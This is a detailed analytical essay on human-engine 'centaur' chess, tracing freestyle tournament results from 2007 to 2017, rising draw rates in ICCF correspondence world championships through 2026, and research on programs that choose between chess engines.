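In the final, three weeks after the qualifier, Mission Control scored 4 out of 9 and came sixth, 2 points behind Rajlich. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, analysed Mission Control's first-round loss to Flyingfatman, the team of the English IT expert Nick Carlin. Carlin steered the game into a sharp opening line and castled on move 21, a fairly new idea that was not in Mission Control's opening book. The engine kept moving quickly even though it had no more book moves to follow. On move 24 Carlin moved a bishop to c7, which worked only because White could give up a rook for a knight six moves later. Mission Control detected the danger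 after its 26th move and resigned.

Mission Control searched an average of about 21 plies (moves by one side) deep. At the critical moment, the sacrifice and the attack that followed lay beyond that depth. A centaur using the same engine can partly overcome this limitation, known as the horizon effect. The player enters a few moves of a promising line and starts a new search from there, which reaches those few moves further. The human has to pick the right line but does not have to calculate the end of it.

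The trap also came from preparation, and it worked only once. In the seventh round Rentner2 tried the same opening against Mission Control, which chose a different 17th move and drew. A centaur that knows its opponent's book can exploit a gap in it, and the operator can repair the gap afterwards. This is a real human contribution, though much of it happens away from the board.

The final standings also make it hard to compare centaurs with engines. The four teams besides Flyingfatman that had qualified as engines alone averaged 3.6 points, and the other six averaged 5.1. This appears to be the best result for centaurs in any of the finals, but the six include the German international master Dennis Breder, who intervened in only two of his nine games. He still shared second place, and Nickel suggested that his strong opening book was one reason. Counting Breder as a centaur credits human move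 selection with points that an engine scored mostly by itself.

The eighth tournament, in April 2008, drew more than 90 entries. ChessBase reported that 55% of games in the qualifier were drawn, compared with about 50% in earlier qualifiers at the same time limit, and that the share of games lasting 30 moves or fewer had risen from 10% to 20%. ChessBase suggested that stronger hardware and software might be the reason.

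### Regan's comparison of move quality

Individual moves provide much more data than tournament standings, which depend on a handful of decisive games. The American computer scientist Kenneth Regan used moves to compare freestyle teams with engines in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He evaluated each move with a newer engine, Stockfish 4, at a search depth of 19 plies.

His unit of analysis was a performance of at least 100 moves, such as one team's games in a tournament. He had 850 from the complete PAL/CSS series. He compared these with 849 engine performances, 425 from computer tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and 424 from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines. Because the two groups were almost equal in size, each should have filled about half the places at the top of a ranking if freestyle teams and engines had played equally well.

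Regan ranked the performances by three measures:

- **Move matching** is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
- **Raw average error** is the average amount by which the played moves fall short of Stockfish's choice, in units of about a pawn.
- **Scaled average error** is the same amount with a correction for the state of the game, because players make larger errors when one side is already ahead.

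He left out positions in which either side was more than three pawns ahead, where precise play matters less.

Freestyle teams clearly led in move matching, taking 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They took slightly less than their half share of the top places on the two error measures. Regan attributed this to the CEGT engines, which made smaller errors than the engines in the other computer events. The CEGT matches gave each side two hours for the first 40 moves, while most freestyle games allowed little more than an hour for all moves, so the engines' advantage may come partly from having more time.

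A team can match the engine's first choice very often and still have a higher average error if its few departures are serious mistakes, or match it less often and have a low average error if its other moves are nearly as good. Average error is the better guide to strength, and the freestyle teams had no lead on that measure. Their success at move matching does suggest that they found the best move more often than engines of their day, at least by a later engine's evaluation.

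Regan acknowledged that Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less than the players had, so it must sometimes have been wrong where they were right. He thought it could still measure the general quality of play across many games. An earlier version of the study had evaluated the moves with Rybka 3, which might have favoured the many teams that played with earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish had no such direct connection, since only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed during the PAL/CSS years. When he added engines from the five years after the series, the freestyle teams still led them in move matching and came closer to parity with them on the error measures.

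The comparison is limited because the 850 performances cover everyone who played enough moves in the freestyle tournaments, including engines playing alone, which made up as much as half the field in some tournaments. If human guidance improved the moves, including these engines would hide part of the improvement. But some of the high places in the rankings may also belong to unaided engines with powerful hardware, and the published counts do not separate them from the centaurs.

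## How the teams' advantage shrank, 2009 to 2017

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The Freestyle Battle, an online tournament for 30 invited players, ran on the InfinityChess server from 4 February to 11 April 2014. Arno Nickel, who had reported on the PAL/CSS series, directed it. The players came from freestyle, engine and correspondence chess. Each played every other player once, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move, and the prizes totalled $20,000.

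Sponsored tournaments for human-engine teams had become rare. Juan Molina, a Spanish player whose screen name is Ozymandias, counted only three worth mentioning in the decade after the PAL/CSS series (Ozymandias, 2019). He thought the time limit in the first, held in 2010, was too short for a team to finish a game. The evidence for these years therefore comes mainly from the other two, held in 2014 and 2017.

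Before each round of the Freestyle Battle, entrants could choose to play as centaurs, entering every move by hand, or to let an engine play automatically from a prepared opening book. After 18 of the 29 rounds, *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported that 16 entrants always played as centaurs, nine usually played as centaurs, three usually let an engine play, and two always did so.

Intagrand won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20½ points out of 29, ahead of Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, who played as maximus and scored 19½, and Uwe Märtens of Germany, who played as Regina_H.Milch and scored 19. These scores come from the final table in The Week in Chess' *Freestyle Battle 2014 (Games)* (2014). The text above the table gives the winner's score as 29, but that is the number of games.

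Intagrand was a team of four led by Anson Williams, who won the seventh PAL/CSS tournament. Its other members included Nelson Hernandez, a specialist in opening books (Ang, 2014, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*). Alcala worked alone, though with several powerful computers, and finished only a point behind.

### What people still did during a game

Nickel thought that by 2014 an engine could handle most positions on its own, but he described six ways a person could still help. The person could decide how long to think, which lines to analyse more deeply, and whether the engine should follow only its best line or several at once. They could also compare different engines, choose between moves that the engines rated equally, and apply knowledge of particular pawn structures.

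Comparing engines had become useful again. Between 2007 and 2010 Rybka was so much stronger than its rivals that checking its analysis against theirs helped little. By 2014 there were three leading engines, and of the 21 players who answered Nickel's survey, 18 used Stockfish, 14 Houdini and 12 Komodo. They typically considered Stockfish the best at tactics and Houdini the most reliable in quiet positions, and thought Komodo had the most endgame knowledge. Disagreements between the engines showed players where to analyse further.

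A person could also still help by choosing between moves that the engine rated as equal. If it rated three moves at 0.00, the player might know that one of them led to a type of position the opponent's engine handled badly.

Much of this work took place before the game. In the fifth round the American correspondence player William Fuller, under the name Takker, beat an automatic engine called akhtar in a French Defence. Alcala had White against akhtar two weeks later and prepared for the same opening, choosing a blocked pawn structure that he believed engines did not understand. The engine repeated the opening up to White's 15th move and then varied, but Alcala could still use Fuller's plan. He gave up a pawn on move 18 to keep Black's pieces tied down, broke through on the kingside on move 45 and checkmated on move 86. Ang's article reproduces Alcala's notes and ends with the claim that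 man and machine "will still beat Machine anytime". As with Carlin's trap for Mission Control in 2007, the engine's operator could have made this preparation harder by changing the opening book.

### What human involvement cost

Centaurs still needed time to operate the programs and agree on a move. An automatic engine plays its prepared moves instantly, and because each move adds 15 seconds to its clock, it finishes the opening with more time than it started with. It also calculates while the opponent is thinking, so if the opponent plays the expected move, it can often reply at once with a move it has already analysed deeply. Nickel added that an engine left alone sometimes finds a key move that a centaur would have underestimated or overlooked.

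People also entered wrong moves. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) listed 15 of the tournament's 435 games that he thought a blunder or technical fault had distorted. He considered the effect on the result clear in five. Three of those involved a slip in entering a move, such as putting a queen on g4 instead of capturing on h4. The fourth involved an engine bug, and in the fifth a player lost an endgame that was a proven draw. Molina estimated that without all these accidents, the top two would have performed only 20 to 30 rating points better than the third-best player, who in his calculation was MiG29, not Märtens. Molina had played in the tournament and made the adjustments himself.

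### The winning move Günes did not play

Nickel's main example of a missed opportunity comes from a ninth-round game between two centaurs, Fuller, who had White, and Erdogan Günes, who played as Erdo. On move 34 Günes was attacking White's king. He could continue the attack with a queen check on h4 or move a rook to a4, which would lead through exchanges to a level endgame. Several engines rated the check at or close to 0.00, which means a draw. Günes trusted them, moved the rook and reached the level endgame.

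The queen check would have won. White's best reply is king to e2. Black then plays a rook to g3, and White's knight takes the pawn on c7, attacking Black's other rook on a8. Black lets White take that rook and advances a pawn to h2. Black's kingside pawns then become unstoppable, but the benefit takes about ten moves to appear. An engine at first evaluates the line as losing a rook for too little in return, so it does not search deeply enough to find the win.

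Nickel tested how long various engines took to find the check, mostly on an ordinary four-core computer. Stockfish took three minutes, Rybka 4 took five, Komodo took seven and Deep Fritz took eleven. Houdini took 80 minutes to prefer the check, and even then rated Black only 0.07 of a pawn ahead. But when the tester entered the line by hand as far as the knight's capture, Stockfish found the pawn advance within about half a minute. Half a minute later it rated Black more than two pawns ahead.

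Günes had spent three and a half minutes on his move, long enough to find the win this way. Fuller noticed the win while he waited, because Komodo was analysing the check on his own computer and he recognised how strong the move was. He told Günes after the game.

The example supports Nickel's claim that a person can help by choosing which line to analyse, but it isn't evidence that centaurs were stronger than engines. Stockfish could have found the win unaided if it had spent three minutes on the move, and the centaur who played Black in the game missed it because he accepted the engines' evaluations.

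### Centaurs against engines after 18 rounds

Nickel's interim report also gives the best measurement of the centaurs' advantage in this period. Of the first 265 games, 96 were between a centaur and an engine playing alone. The centaurs led by 53½ points to 42½. Nickel's figures for each colour give this breakdown:

| Centaur's colour | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins | Centaur's score |
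|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The rating formula, turned around, converts a score into a rating difference:

d = 400 × log₁₀(53.5 / 42.5) ≈ 40

The centaurs' average score of 0.557 means they performed about 40 Elo points better than the engines, though some of this could be luck. For this mixture of wins, draws and losses, the standard deviation of a single result is 0.305 points, which gives a standard error of 0.305/√96 = 0.031 for the average. The 95% interval is therefore 0.496 to 0.618, or about −3 to +84 Elo points. Because this interval just reaches zero, the result suggests an advantage for the centaurs but doesn't quite establish one.

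The centaurs also had White, which is an advantage, in 54 of the 96 games. Giving the two colours equal weight lowers their score to 54.4% and their lead to about 31 points, with an interval from −9 to +72. Nickel expected the colours to even out in the later rounds, but his count stops at round 18.

Centaurs won 24 games against engines, 20 of them with White. Nickel concluded that centaurs benefited mainly from exploiting an advantage gained in the opening, and that their superiority almost vanished without one. Alcala's win against akhtar, in which preparation was decisive, fits this conclusion.

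Their lead also depended on which engine they faced. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi used Cryptic, a private engine, on powerful computers, and it played 30 of the 96 games. The centaurs won four of these, lost four and drew 22. Against all other engines they won 20, lost nine and drew 37, a score of 58%. Cryptic's hardware may explain the difference. The centaurs also had less chance to study Cryptic because it was not on sale, whereas they could run Stockfish or Houdini at home and look for weaknesses.

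### Two grandmasters with an old version of Rybka

In the summer of 2014, a group of enthusiasts in Hillsborough, California, paired a strong grandmaster with an outdated engine and had them play against Stockfish, to see whether the human could make up the difference between the engines.

Daniel Naroditsky played the first match on 19 July and described it in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (2014). He used Rybka 3, a 2008 engine rated about 3050, against Stockfish 5, rated 3290. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and Stockfish had no opening book. Naroditsky lost the first three games and drew the fourth. Rybka alone would be expected to score about 0.8 points in four games against an engine rated 240 points higher, so the pair's half point gives no sign that he closed the gap. Four games are too few to show that he made Rybka weaker.

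Naroditsky's notes describe when he followed Rybka and when he overrode it. On move 15 of the first game he "blindly followed" its suggestion of a small pawn move, which lost a pawn and effectively the game. On move 28 he rejected its correct advice because he no longer trusted the engine. In the third game he again rejected a correct suggestion and gave Stockfish the initiative.

In the second game, Naroditsky came closer to playing as a centaur should. He chose a locked position he thought he could not lose, and on move 16 he correctly overrode Rybka. He held the position for 55 moves. Then, tired, he quickly played a pawn move that Rybka had briefly rated best, and it lost the game. He wrote that he would never have played it if he had given the position any thought himself.

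Naroditsky's draw also came from overriding Rybka. In the last game he chose the King's Indian Defence, the opening he knew best, although Rybka rated it badly. The centre became completely blocked. Stockfish still evaluated White's position as better, but it could not make progress and moved its pieces back and forth until 50 moves had passed without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw. Naroditsky later regretted blocking the position so completely, because he might otherwise have been able to play for a win.

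These games show how hard it is to override an engine well. Naroditsky had knowledge of blocked positions that Rybka lacked, but he had to recognise when it applied, with limited time and against an opponent that punished nearly every mistake.

Hikaru Nakamura, then the highest-rated player in the United States, played the second match on 23 August. Nitro's announcement, *Nakamura vs Stockfish, public match 8/23*, describes two different contests that day. In the first two games, Nakamura could use Rybka 3 on a 2008 MacBook, while Stockfish ran on an eight-core Mac Pro without an opening book or endgame tables. According to the game list *Nakamura / Rybka*, he drew with White in 56 moves and lost with Black in 146.

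In the other two games he had no computer help, but he played White and Stockfish started with one pawn missing. According to the match announcement, the roll of a die decided which pawn. ChessNetwork's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Stockfish minus b-pawn* reports that it was the b-pawn in the last game. Comments after the match imply that he drew one of these games and lost the other. These two games measure how an unaided grandmaster does with a material advantage, so they should not count towards the results of human-engine teams. In the six assisted games of the two matches, the grandmasters scored one point.

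Spectators disagreed about why Nakamura lost his assisted game. One person in the same thread, who had watched all eleven hours, thought he would have drawn if he had not pressed for a win. But when another contributor analysed the position, Stockfish's top choice on move 115 was the same pawn advance that had looked like an attempt to win, so Nakamura may have been defending a difficult position.

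Uri Blass, a correspondence grandmaster, argued in that discussion that Nakamura with Rybka was weaker than Stockfish but stronger than either Nakamura or Rybka alone. If so, the team had synergy in the strict sense but still lost to a better engine. Replacing Rybka with Stockfish would have produced better moves than adding a grandmaster to Rybka. Neither match tested whether a grandmaster using Stockfish could beat Stockfish alone, a question readers raised in the comments below Naroditsky's article.

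### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

InfinityChess held its next large freestyle tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, in the spring of 2017, again with $20,000 in prizes. According to Ozymandias and Steamhammer in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, about 60 players signed up before it started, and about a third of them were freestylers. Most games were therefore between engines. The organisers paired players with similar scores, so the entrants did not all play each other, whereas in 2014 they had.

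During the event Molina posted his own performance ratings, which estimate how strongly each entrant had played from the results and the strength of the opponents. After 20 rounds, leaving out an entrant who had played only one game, these were the leaders:

| Entry | Played as | Points | Games | Performance rating, calculated by Molina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Engine | 11½ | 20 | 2600 |
| Soloman | Engine | 11½ | 20 | 2594 |
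| Thomas_A_Anderson | Centaur | 11 | 20 | 2589 |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Centaur | 11 | 20 | 2588 |
| Regina_H.Milch | Centaur | 10½ | 19 | 2587 |

Molina altered some results to reflect what he considered the players' real performance. He left out forfeits and games that ended in a lost connection. He counted games decided by a mouse slip as draws unless the winner already had a clearly winning position. He also found eight cases where the tournament database gave the wrong playing mode for an entrant in some round. His table is one participant's careful estimate and cannot replace the official standings.

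The leaders were too close to rank with confidence. Molina put the draw rate at 89% after 12 rounds. At that rate, luck alone moves a 20-game score up or down by about three-quarters of a point, which is more than the half point that separated Zor from the two top-scoring centaurs. Molina also thought Zor had been lucky in its opponents. Two of its first 12 were rated more than 200 points lower, and the second repeated the first one's losing line as far as move 26.

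The final order is only partly clear. Ozymandias wrote in *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion after the event, that Soloman had tied for first place although its performance was the 17th best. Thomas A. Anderson, the centaur in the table, wrote that the tie-break had left him in third place. Neither says who shared first place with Soloman, but Zor is the obvious candidate, since the two were level after 20 rounds.

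The tie-break mattered because so many players had nearly the same score. It used the results of a player's opponents, so an opponent who played badly or left early could affect the prizes. Anderson believed that an opponent who quit after the first round might have cost him thousands of dollars.

### Where the wins came from

Draws had become steadily more common. Players had drawn 37% of the games in the main tournament of the second PAL/CSS event in 2006, 55% in the qualifier of 2008 and about 67% in the first 18 rounds of the Freestyle Battle. These events had different entrants and time limits, but the increase is large. Nickel had noted in 2014 that ordinary computers could now play many endgames without errors, so an opponent with better equipment could no longer win them as easily.

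Thomas Zipproth, who developed the opening book Cerebellum, discussed the change with Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias. While adding lines to his book over the previous year and a half, he had found that calculation could solve nearly every difficult opening position. Completely closed positions, fortresses and some endgames were exceptions, but they seldom occurred. He thought most wins in the Ultimate Challenge came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak opponents. He also warned that mouse slips, lost connections and missed games would decide tournaments if players could not avoid them.

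A game from another InfinityChess event, in August 2017, shows how an error in an opening book can decide a game. Soloman had White against an entry called Paul, and both were running Stockfish. Paul's book followed a line in which White gave up a knight for an attack, and the book's moves ended on move 13. White had scored almost 82% from that position in earlier games. Paul's engine still evaluated the game as exactly level on move 18, and by the time it rated White more than a pawn and a half ahead, three moves later, it was too late. Whoever maintained the book could have prevented the loss by checking the statistics.

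Openings that gave White good winning chances were also becoming harder to find. Molina examined more than half a million engine games from the previous year and found that 91% of those that reached the Marshall Attack, in which Black gives up a pawn for active pieces, were drawn. In 2014 most of the centaurs' wins against engines had come with White, and Nickel had traced their lead to opening advantages. If strong defences had since removed many of those advantages, the centaurs had lost much of the basis for their lead.

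### Whether centaurs were still slightly better

Participants who had seen the same games disagreed about whether people still had anything to add. Patrik Schoupal, who played as EtaoinShrdlu and was among the most successful centaurs, thought they did not. In a statement posted in the discussion by Anderson, carldaman and Ozymandias, he wrote that engines could now draw a game on their own and that no human could suggest anything "which they don't already see". He was considering giving up such events.

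Anderson disagreed. He enjoyed following the games of Schoupal, Märtens and a few others because he could still find good moves and strategies that were not the engines' first choice. But a good alternative may be no better than the engine's first choice. To show that these overrides improved the team's results, one would need to know how the engine's move would have fared.

Jef Kaan, a correspondence player, believed that he did better as a centaur because he could use his own opening book, which he could not do in automatic mode. He could also compare several engines at critical moments and pick an aggressive move that fitted his sense of where an attack might work. Molina looked at two wins that he took to be Kaan's and found that the opponents' poor opening moves had contributed to both. He agreed that a centaur played better than an engine but considered the difference negligible, and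 called playing as a centaur "more a question of style than one of strength".

Molina's table allows a rough check. After 20 rounds, the centaurs' combined score was three points below even. Games between centaurs don't affect this total, because every point one gains another loses, so the deficit came entirely from games against engines. If the pairings mixed centaurs and engines at random, the two groups played about 300 games against each other. The centaurs therefore scored about 49%, or roughly 7 Elo points worse than the engines, with a 95% interval of about 13 Elo points either way.

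Three weak entrants, Sunnytown, olivierevan and claexit, account for more than the centaurs' whole deficit. Together they scored 6½ points below even in their centaur games. Zipproth noticed that some of the weakest players mostly chose to play as centaurs, and he declined to draw conclusions from their results. The remaining centaurs scored slightly better than even, though some of their points came from beating those three.

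Entrants who played both as centaurs and as engines provide a fairer comparison, since the person was the same and the equipment presumably similar. Paul scored 54% in 12 games as a centaur and 50% in eight as an engine, and Harry_Potter scored 58% in six and 50% in 14. McDermont and newton296 did better as engines. McDermont scored 56% as an engine and 50% as a centaur, and newton296 scored 57% and 46%. With so few games, half a point more or less in a player's score would change each percentage by several percentage points.

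The best estimate of the centaurs' advantage over engines fell from about 40 Elo points in 2014, or 31 with the colours balanced, to around zero in 2017. The competitors differed between the two years, and the 2014 figure is uncertain enough that part of the fall may be due to luck. The 2017 results are also consistent with a small advantage for the most skilled centaurs, which Molina believed existed. About nine games in ten were drawn, so the tournament was far too short to detect an advantage that small.

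## What draws can and cannot show, 2017 to 2026

In the 2017 freestyle event, about nine games in ten ended in draws. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines freely, the share has since come close to 100%. Two players of different skill can draw every game against each other, so these draws don't prove that the human partner no longer contributes anything, although people often cite them as proof.

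### Why near-perfect players draw

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, already called this the view of all experts, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Yet 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches. Modern players draw more often because they make far fewer mistakes.

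A player can be ahead and still have no way to win. For example, a king and bishop cannot checkmate a lone king. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* estimated that between top engines, an opening that favours White by about one pawn leads to a win about half the time, but at 0.8 of a pawn nearly every game is a draw. So if one player gives away 0.3 of a pawn twice in a level position and the opponent gives away nothing, the game will probably still end in a draw, even though the opponent played better.

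This makes small differences in skill very hard to measure. Suppose player A makes a losing mistake in 10% of games and player B in 20%, and never both in the same game. A then scores 55%, a lead of 35 Elo points, and about 116 games are enough for that lead to exceed twice its standard error. If engines prevent nine in ten of these mistakes, A errs in 1% of games and B in 2%. A still errs half as often as B, but scores only 50.5%, a lead of 3.5 points, and the same test takes about 1,200 games.

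The draw rate also limits the lead a player can show. If a share D of the games has a winner, a player who wins all of those games scores 0.5 + D/2. In the 2017 event D was about 0.11, so the highest possible score was 55.5%, or 38 Elo points above the opposition. With one decisive game in a hundred, the limit is 3.5 Elo points.

### The correspondence world championships

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) gives players 50 days for every ten moves. Its world championship final is normally a round robin of 136 games between 17 players. The table's figures for the 29th to 32nd finals come from counts by the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), and the later figures come from the ICCF.

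| Final | Games finished | Draws | Decisive games | Known causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29th, begun 2015 | 136 | 123 | 13 | |
| 30th | 136 | 127 | 9 | |
| 31st | 136 | 121 | 15 | |
| 32nd, begun 2020 | 136 | 119 | 17 | One player lost 13 |
| 33rd, begun 2022 | 136 | 126 | 10 | A player's death |
| 34th, begun 2024 | About 57 of 105 | All | 0 | |

The 32nd final appears to have been the most decisive of the six, but only because Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 of his 16 games. Of the 120 games that didn't involve him, 116 were draws, according to the Chess.com thread *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Bock may have lost by running out of time, which the federation scores as a loss, rather than through bad moves. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one contributor checked a couple of his losses with Stockfish and found the final positions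 even.

Jon Edwards of the United States won that final on tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. He wrote in the *ICGA Journal* article *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that one of the wins came from a clerical error by his opponent.

The 33rd final ended on 11 August 2025 with ten decisive games. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, attributed all ten wins to the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former world champion. The ten players who won these games drew all their others and now share the title. The other six had drawn with Dronov and were also unbeaten, so they finished half a point behind. Forum posts that give this final 126 draws and no decisive games therefore misstate the official result, although they are right that nobody won through better moves.

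This is a real change from the earlier finals. About 9% of games in the 29th to 31st finals had a winner, and if that rate had still applied, the chance of 126 draws in a row would have been below one in 100,000. The losses in the 29th final's 13 decisive games were spread among several players, and even the last-placed player lost only three, according to ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*.

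The 34th final began on 20 December 2024 with only 15 players, because the federation could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. By 23 August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The federation has postponed the 35th final to 2027, again hoping to find 17 players. But interest has not fallen at the lowest stage, the preliminaries, which attracted 221 players in 2026, up from 180 the year before.

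Draws are now also usual in the events that lead to the final. In a candidates' section that ran from 2017 to 2019, the last-placed player won one game and lost three (ICCF's *WC37/ct03, WCCC37CT03*). In a semi-final section that began in 2023, the five lowest-placed players had lost one game between them when 70 of the 78 games were over (ICCF's *WC47/sf 3, WCCC47SF 3*). For the 2024 candidates' sections, a contributor to the Lichess thread counted 136 draws and one decisive game, which he attributed to a blunder. His count is unofficial, and it is incomplete because games in those sections were still in progress in August 2026.

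Some of the remaining losses are clearly human errors. In a qualifying game discussed in the same thread, Black recaptured with a knight instead of the queen and lost the equivalent of six pawns. Even a weak engine running in a web browser finds the right move immediately. Black may have overridden the engine or entered the wrong move, but either way the engine alone would have done better.

Shuffling the starting position does not always produce a clear winner. The federation's seven-player Chess960 World Cup final ran from August 2022 to June 2026 and still needed an extra tie-break, which favoured the lower-rated player (KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026)).

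### What Edwards thinks he added

Edwards believes that people can still improve on engines, but his best examples are from before neural networks became standard in engines. Against Carlos Cruzado Duenas he reached a position in which an opening manual gave only castling. Engines favored castling because it won a pawn, but the resulting endgame was a draw, since Black could block the dark squares. Edwards instead moved a rook to b5 and reached a different endgame, which he won on move 77. He says the engines of the time could not search far enough ahead to evaluate it correctly.

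His main example from the 32nd final is a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to force a black pawn on the b-file to advance to b3, because he thought he could then win on the other side of the board. It took him 38 moves to make the pawn advance one square. In a comment reproduced in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, he claimed that no computer would consider or find this sequence. But the next part of the plan would have exceeded the limit of 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so he tried something else, and Osipov held the draw.

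Even if no engine would have suggested the plan, ordinary engine moves might have led to the same draw. In the interview *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* (Carter, 2023), Edwards called computers "miserable planners", but in his journal article he wrote more cautiously that long manoeuvres behind fixed pawns were perhaps the main hope left for humans.

In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023), like Nickel, sees a role for people in choosing between moves that an engine rates almost equally. He bases the choice on earlier games with the same pawn structure. The choice affects the result only if one of the moves gives the opponent a real chance to go wrong. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023), Uri Blass said he expected finalists to play some moves that Stockfish did not suggest but did not rate as mistakes. He assumed that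 everyone checked their moves with Stockfish first. If the opponent also checks with an engine, such a move will rarely create a problem that the engine cannot solve.

### Three claims that the draws do not separate

People who say that humans no longer matter in chess may mean that:

- **Humans add nothing.** An engine playing its own first choices on the same hardware would do equally well.
- **Humans add too little to change results.** They sometimes improve a position, but not by enough to turn a draw into a win.
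- **Humans add something that more computing power would replace.** They direct the analysis well, but an engine with more processors or more time would find the same moves.

A human contribution can be both too small to matter and replaceable by hardware. All three claims are compatible with a championship in which every game is drawn. The ICCF finals are also poorly suited to testing which claim is right, because every game has a person on each side. If all the finalists improved on Stockfish by the same amount, they would still draw with each other.

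After 126 draws in a row, the true share of decisive games could still be about 2.3%, the upper end of a 95% interval. A player who won all of those decisive games would be about eight Elo points ahead of the field.

A better test would enter unaided engines in the same event as teams using the same engine, with equal hardware and time. All entrants would play from unbalanced openings, which give one side an advantage close to the boundary between a draw and a win. Opponents would play each opening twice, swapping colours after the first game. If White wins both games, or both are draws, the players finish level. If one player scores 1½ out of 2, the other has made a decisive mistake, by either failing to win a won position or losing a drawn one.

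Engine testers already do this. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the two engines play each of 50 openings chosen by people twice, once from each side. The Lichess contributor says that Stockfish's developers also measure progress from unbalanced openings, since balanced ones no longer reveal it. If so, an engine can become stronger without getting better results from the normal starting position, and the same could be true of a human-engine team.

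The claims predict different results in such a test:

| What the human adds | Against the same engine on equal hardware | Against the same engine with much more hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Level | The engine leads |
| Too little to change normal results | The team leads slightly | The engine probably leads |
| Something computing power would replace | The team leads | The lead disappears |

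One could also measure the human's contribution in hardware, by adding processors to the unaided engine until it matched the team. If no amount were enough, the person would be adding something that computing power does not replace. Ordinary correspondence results cannot show whether any amount would be enough. Uski thought that Tansel Turgut, one of the ten champions of the 33rd final, had a computer that could run 256 threads. If Uski was right, even that much hardware did not produce a single win over the board.

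The test would need about 2,000 games, played as 1,000 pairs, if one pair in ten produced a winner and the team won 60% of those. The team's lead would then exceed twice the standard error. If the openings were balanced and only one game in a hundred was decisive, it would take 10,000 games to establish the same 60% share.

Since 2017 nobody appears to have run such a test with human players. In the discussion by Anderson and colleagues after that year's freestyle event, Thomas Zipproth suggested fixed, risky openings that would change every second round, starting with the King's Gambit. Juan Molina objected that the result could depend on whether a player met a strong or weak opponent in a given opening. Playing each opening from both sides against the same opponent would largely solve this. But the InfinityChess server later suspended its service.

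Somebody could enter an ICCF event and play only Stockfish's first choices. The Lichess contributor expected three minutes of calculation per move to be enough to draw every game this way, but he knew nobody who had tried. Even if he were right, this would show only that a person is unnecessary for drawing, and a person might still add something not visible in drawn games.

### Programs that choose between programs

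Early centaurs had to decide which engine to trust when their engines disagreed. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, that a program now does this job. He quoted a news report about a group of up to ten chess programs working together. The research behind that report is *Diversifying AI* (2023), by Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind.

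They trained ten versions of AlphaZero inside a single neural network, with an extra input identifying which version is playing. One version, player 0, learned only to win. The other nine also received a reward for putting their pieces on different squares from those favoured by the most similar version. Once two versions differed by a set amount, this reward fell to zero, leaving only the reward for winning. Together, the ten played as many training games as one ordinary AlphaZero would have.

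Zahavy and colleagues then matched the team against ordinary AlphaZero from 74 unbalanced openings that the grandmaster Matthew Sadler selected. They repeated the games 500 times with different random settings, giving each side about a tenth of a second per move. Player 0 alone scored 54.25%, a lead of about 30 Elo points. Using whichever player had the best record in each opening raised the lead to about 40 points, and a modified rule for near-ties raised it to 50. So more than half of the team's advantage came from training the players together, and choosing between them added 10 to 20 points.

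This choice was also simpler than Cowen's description suggests. In the matches, the program chose one player for the whole game, based on how each had done in hundreds of other games from the same opening against the same opponent. This is more like a centaur's preparation than a decision between conflicting suggestions at the board. On puzzles, the researchers instead had the program choose a move after all ten players had searched the position. On 200 puzzles that chess enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for engines, this method solved 9 percentage points more than player 0. On the other four sets, the gain was under 2 points, and on one of them it was slightly negative. The program did worse when it switched between players during a single search.

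The experiment shows that a program can benefit from choosing between other programs, but not that it chooses better than a person, because no person attempted the same task. All ten players were versions of AlphaZero, whereas a centaur could compare engines that different teams had built on different principles.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, looked more closely at how a team chooses between its partners' moves. They paired Maia, a network that imitates human players rated about 1900, with Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. When the two selected different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish from 500 openings.

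When the partners were about equally strong, Maia scored 40% alone and Leela 35%. With a stronger version of Stockfish as manager, the team scored 48%. Letting the manager search much deeper raised this only to about 50%, although at that depth it would have scored 94% playing its own moves. The best manager, with 54%, had learned only from game results and saw the position but not the two proposed moves. The researchers think this is probably because a strong engine rates a move by how well it could continue from there itself, but in these games the weaker partners had to continue. Knowing the partners helped more than being very good at chess, which fits Zackary Stephen's belief that his thousands of engine games were his main qualification.

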